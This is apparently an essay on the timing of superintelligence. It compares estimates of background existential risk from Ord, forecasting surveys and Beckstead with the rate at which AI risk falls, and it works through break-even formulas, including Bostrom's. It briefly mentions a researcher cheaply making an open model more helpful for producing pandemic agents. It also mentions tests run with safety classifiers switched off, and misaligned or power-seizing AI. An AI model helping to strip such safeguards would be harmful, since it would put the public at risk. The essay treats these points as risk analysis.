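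Thorstad examines three grounds for expecting risk to fall. One is growing wisdom, which he finds too vague to support the enormous fall that the hypothesis needs. Another is settling other planets, which would protect against asteroids but much less against a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks seem to come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it.

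Thorstad's doubts favour waiting only if they also apply to a world with aligned superintelligence, a question he sets aside in a note as too large for the paper. If the danger will not end by itself but a superintelligence could end it, superintelligence becomes more valuable and the case for developing it sooner gets stronger.

The researcher Carl Shulman expects such a world to become very safe. The reference entry *time of perils* quotes his 2022 comment on another essay, *The discount rate is not zero*. In it, he predicted that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and that advanced technology would make stable policies possible. The AI systems policing those threats could also enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This would bring the remaining hazard close to zero, but only if states agreed to such a treaty or one power imposed it.

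### Rivals or a single ruler

Alignment does not secure that agreement. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. A system that understands nature deeply enough to cure diseases will also come close to what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that could kill nearly everyone. Even if one company's system refuses to reveal them, armies, open-source groups and rival states will want systems with fewer restrictions, and they can reuse much of the same research to build them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars making an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

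Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment research increases existential risk. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made ChatGPT polite enough to become popular, and its success drew huge investment into the race for more powerful systems. In Binder's terms, alignment research can raise *p* while bringing *T* forward, and may do little about *h*.

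Nielsen also gives the best answer to his own argument, which is that people could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use superintelligence to help with both. Institutions have coped with most inventions this way. He doubts that they can adapt fast enough, but this is a judgement about the speed of change and does not show that defence must fail.

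A single dominant power could prevent a contest between rival systems, but it might never give up control. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might change sides, whereas an automated army and bureaucracy could remain loyal indefinitely, with their values copied unchanged from one generation of machines to the next. If the regime wasted humanity's potential, this would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted. The risk that someone seizes power at the launch is part of the step risk, so *p* should measure the chance that the system is aligned and that its owners do not misuse it. Research on the AI alone would not make misuse less likely.

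### The danger from AI short of superintelligence

AI itself may also raise the background hazard before the launch. Bostrom (2026) warns that systems just short of general human ability could spread the capacity to make bioweapons, control swarms of drones, disrupt politics or provoke a major war. They might also speed up medicine, but new treatments need long trials before they save many lives. He therefore expects any sudden change in death rates at that stage to be an increase, and sees this as a reason to keep pauses short once such systems exist. In his model, though, doubling the yearly death rate to one in twenty shortens the best pauses only a little.

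The same premise can support slowing down earlier. If advanced AI raises the hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, a year of waiting is five times as dangerous after those systems arrive as it is before. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban on research and computing infrastructure to stop development before that point. Bostrom favors pausing late because he expects researchers to learn faster when they can study the real system. Suppose the chance of alignment is 80%, and a year's work would raise it to 81% if done early or to 84% if done late. Pausing late is then better, because it gains an extra three percentage points and lowers humanity's chance of survival by only an extra 0.4%. If early and late research were equally productive, pausing early would be better.

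Experiments can partly show how far current AI has already raised other risks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled reverse genetics, a set of techniques that scientists can use to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody received human guidance. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks.

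This result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, since practical skill seems to have remained an obstacle. But a trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, it did not test trained biologists, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

Forecasters expect the wider danger from AI to grow with its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters), and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Participants most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Such events would fall far short of existential catastrophes.

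The survey also covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It compared slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, with rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
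|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Half of the 10% risk in the rapid scenario comes after 2050, at least twenty years after AI has overtaken people. These experts therefore seem to expect a lasting risk of roughly 0.1% a year in the second half of the century, rather than a single dangerous moment.

The forecasts also give little sign that these experts expect powerful AI to make the other dangers much smaller this century. With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians do not strictly combine in this way, and a catastrophe on this scale need not be existential. The rapid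 scenario also includes worlds where AI is misaligned, so it does not isolate what an aligned superintelligence would do.

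## How large the other risks are, and how much delay they allow

The break-even formula requires a value for *d*, the background hazard. Nobody can measure it, so the available estimates are all judgements. They range from about 0.001% to about 0.16% a year, partly because some people are more worried than others and partly because they were estimating different things.

### The main estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire at a conference on these risks in Oxford. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. Among specific causes, the median estimates were highest for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, at 5% each, followed by wars of all kinds at 4%, engineered pandemics at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the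 results with "a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are also probably more worried than most.

Ord's personal estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, including a 1 in 10 chance from unaligned AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament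 also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Source | Outcome | Any cause | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 17% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| 2022 experts | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.55% |
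| 2022 superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 2022 experts | Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 12% | 8% |

The institute's 2026 survey used the same definition of a catastrophe. Its median expert forecasts, assuming rapid AI progress, were a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which are close to the 2022 forecasts.

### Ord's estimates, risk by risk

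Ord's list is the most complete, and most later discussion starts from it.

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| *All natural risks* | *1 in 10,000* |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
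| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| *All man-made risks* | *1 in 6* |
| *Total* | *1 in 6* |

Without AI, these risks combine to roughly 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. Almost 60% of that comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics. Nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and the other risks people usually worry about together contribute less than 4% of the total.

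Natural risks are the smallest and have the best evidence. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. No such record exists for engineered viruses, and there can't be one for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

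Michael Aird, who also compiled a database of existential risk estimates, discussed the weaker rows of Ord's table in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). The "other" row covers dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird was surprised that Ord rated it about twenty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord said each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but Aird suspected that this understated the uncertainty, because estimates that close would be remarkably accurate for this subject.

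Which risks make up the total matters as much as its size for the timing of superintelligence. Someone who accepts Ord's figure for engineered pandemics but gives no weight to the "unforeseen" and "other" rows would put the background hazard at about 0.04% a year instead of 0.09%. It is also hard to say how much of the risk in those two rows an aligned superintelligence would remove. It might prevent a nanotechnology accident, but it could make a permanent dictatorship easier to maintain, and it might invent some of the unforeseen dangers.

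In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described how the risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He judged the existential risk from climate change to be lower. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. The changes in pandemic risk were mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years, but language models might help more people make a pathogen.

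These changes matter a great deal for policy on each risk but barely affect *d*. If the risk from climate change vanished and the risk from nuclear war tripled, Ord's non-AI total would still be about 9%. Only a revised estimate for engineered pandemics or unknown technologies could change that total much.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Ord's estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe, whereas the tournament's extinction questions covered only a fall in the population below 5,000. The median superforecaster thought nuclear weapons were more than fifty times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4%) as to cause extinction (0.074%). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this is partly because a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and because people live on remote islands and in the Arctic. Participants also disagreed about how severe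 a nuclear winter would be.

The existential risk lies somewhere between those two numbers, depending on how often the survivors would fail to rebuild. If one nuclear catastrophe in ten did permanent damage, the superforecasters' figure would become 0.4%, four times Ord's. Their main disagreement with him is about engineered pandemics. Hadshar reports that they gave a 0.01% chance of extinction from this cause, while Ord gave a 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe. Ord's figure is more than 300 times theirs, and the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe can hardly explain such a large gap on its own.

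Subtracting the median estimate of AI risk from the median estimate of total risk doesn't reliably give the median estimate of non-AI risk. Suppose three forecasters put the total risk at 10%, 20% and 30%, and the AI risk at 9%, 2% and 5% respectively. The median total is 20% and the median for AI is 5%, a difference of 15%. But subtracting each forecaster's AI figure from their own total gives 1%, 18% and 25%, with a median of 18%.

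The discrepancy is much larger in the tournament. Subtracting the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI from their estimate of the total leaves a non-AI risk of 0.62%. Adding up their medians for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes gives only 0.09%, or roughly 0.001% a year. Neither calculation is strictly correct. Some of the difference may reflect causes that the tournament did not ask about separately, and some may arise because people have trouble with very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are more used to such numbers, but nobody has shown that the effect doesn't apply to them.

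The institute's first check of the tournament's accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), covers 38 of the 172 questions. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not significantly correlated with how much long-term risk they expected.

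The check gives little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' higher ones, because both groups expected a few years without a global catastrophe. The error about AI suggests that superintelligence may arrive sooner than most participants thought, but it provides little evidence about the size of *d*.

### Beckstead's model

In 2015 Nick Beckstead, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the 2008 survey to estimate the effect of advanced AI arriving slightly sooner. His model, in *Differential Technological Development*, assigns 5 percentage points of the survey's 19% risk to AI and spreads the other 14 evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. It assumes that a safe AI would make the other risks negligible, so each year of earlier arrival removes 14/85, or about 0.16, percentage points of other risk. An increase in the risk from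 AI from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative rise of 3.3%, would cancel the benefit of arriving one year earlier.

Beckstead found no reasonable way to model how much a year of haste would raise the risk from AI, but he gave an example. If twenty more years of research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%, then each year of haste adds 0.125 points on average. That is less than 0.16 points, so haste reduces the total risk. But if research lowers AI risk by a constant percentage each year, the early years remove more than the later ones. The first year then removes about 0.17 points, which makes waiting that year slightly better than hurrying.

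Beckstead concluded that the net effect was unclear. He had little confidence in the survey, and his estimate of 14 points comes from subtracting one median from another. He also noted that the dangers from future technology will not be spread evenly over the century. If nanotechnology would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2049 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. AI might protect people from biological weapons and still leave nuclear weapons as destructive as before. Preparation might achieve more when AI is close, or another year of it might already add little. The pace of progress could also affect which country or company develops advanced AI first, which the model leaves out.

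How much delay is justified also depends on how large AI risk is relative to the other risks. Beckstead calculated that if AI is as dangerous as all other existential risks combined, which is close to Ord's view, a 1.2% rise in AI risk cancels the benefit of superintelligence arriving a year sooner. If AI is ten times as dangerous as the others combined, a 0.12% rise is enough.

### The estimates in the break-even formula

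The table below applies the formula *q* = *d*/(*d* + *r*) to four estimates of the background hazard, *d*, where *r* is the rate at which AI risk falls. The result, *q*, is the AI risk at which humanity should stop waiting and launch. The experts' estimate comes from the same dubious subtraction of medians, so it is only a rough guide.

| Background hazard | AI risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
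|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% a year (2008 survey) | 14% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.09% a year (Ord) | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.04% a year (2022 experts) | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 0.001% a year (2022 superforecasters) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.003% |

If AI risk falls by 10% a year, even the highest estimate of the other risks from these sources would not justify launching a system with a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks the risk from AI is far higher than 2%. His 1 in 10 estimate combines a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. The 20% figure is the relevant one for deciding when to launch.

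Suppose AI risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. At Ord's background hazard, humanity should wait about 30 years, until AI risk is a little under 0.9%. Waiting would add about a 2.7% risk from other dangers, but it would still raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 96%.

When the background hazard falls, the wait grows by a much smaller factor. The superforecasters' figure is ninety times smaller than Ord's, but it implies a wait of about 75 years, only two and a half times the wait implied by Ord's. AI risk halves every seven years in this example, so each halving of the background hazard adds about seven years to the wait.

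The speed of safety research matters more for what the delay achieves. If AI risk falls by 30% a year, the best wait at Ord's hazard is about 14 years, and the chance of a good outcome rises to over 98%. If it falls by 1% a year, the best wait is almost 90 years, and the chance rises only to about 85%. Expecting any steady rate to last for decades is also optimistic, since researchers will probably solve the easier problems first.

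### Thirty years or eight months

Bostrom (2026) reached a very different answer from the same starting point. His model uses a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today, and maximises their life expectancy. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left, modelled as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The model assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which lowers the yearly risk to about 0.07% and raises life expectancy to 1,400 years.

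If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than 40. When people can wait for a safer system, the expected number of years is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *q*(*t*))/*m*₁,

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, *t* is the length of the wait and *q*(*t*) is the AI risk at that time. The first term is the life people can expect before the launch, and the second is their chance of living to see it succeed, multiplied by the years they would then gain. Setting the rate of change to zero gives a break-even risk of

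*q* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If AI risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 18.6%. A system with a 20% risk is already close to that, so the best wait is about eight months.

The short wait in Bostrom's model is due almost entirely to ordinary death, which he puts at 2.5% a year, almost thirty times Ord's background hazard. Adding Ord's hazard to the model shortens the wait from eight months to about five, whereas using Ord's hazard alone lengthens it to 30 years. At Bostrom's rate, more than half of the people now alive would die during those 30 years. That would be a terrible loss to them, but it would not threaten humanity's survival, since other people would be born. Bostrom left the analysis that counts future generations for later work, so his eight-month figure is not evidence that nuclear war or engineered pandemics justify haste.

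Even for existing people, eight months is probably too short a wait. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years, when most people are still fairly young. With 0.76% in the same formula, the break-even risk is 6% and the best wait is about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but still nearer to a decade than to eight months.

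In Bostrom's own extensions of the model, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait in this example to about two and a half years. The wait shortens again if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. In his more detailed model, where safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it.

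### The cost of a short wait

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a much shorter delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

At Ord's background hazard, a 90-day delay adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk from other existential threats. If AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the same delay lowers it by about half a percentage point, more than twenty times as much. The delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered AI risk only from 20% to 19.98%. If developers had to wait 90 days before each of ten successive generations, the total delay would be about two and a half years. This would add about 0.2 percentage points of other existential risk, which is still small compared with the four or more points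 of AI risk that steady research would remove in that time.
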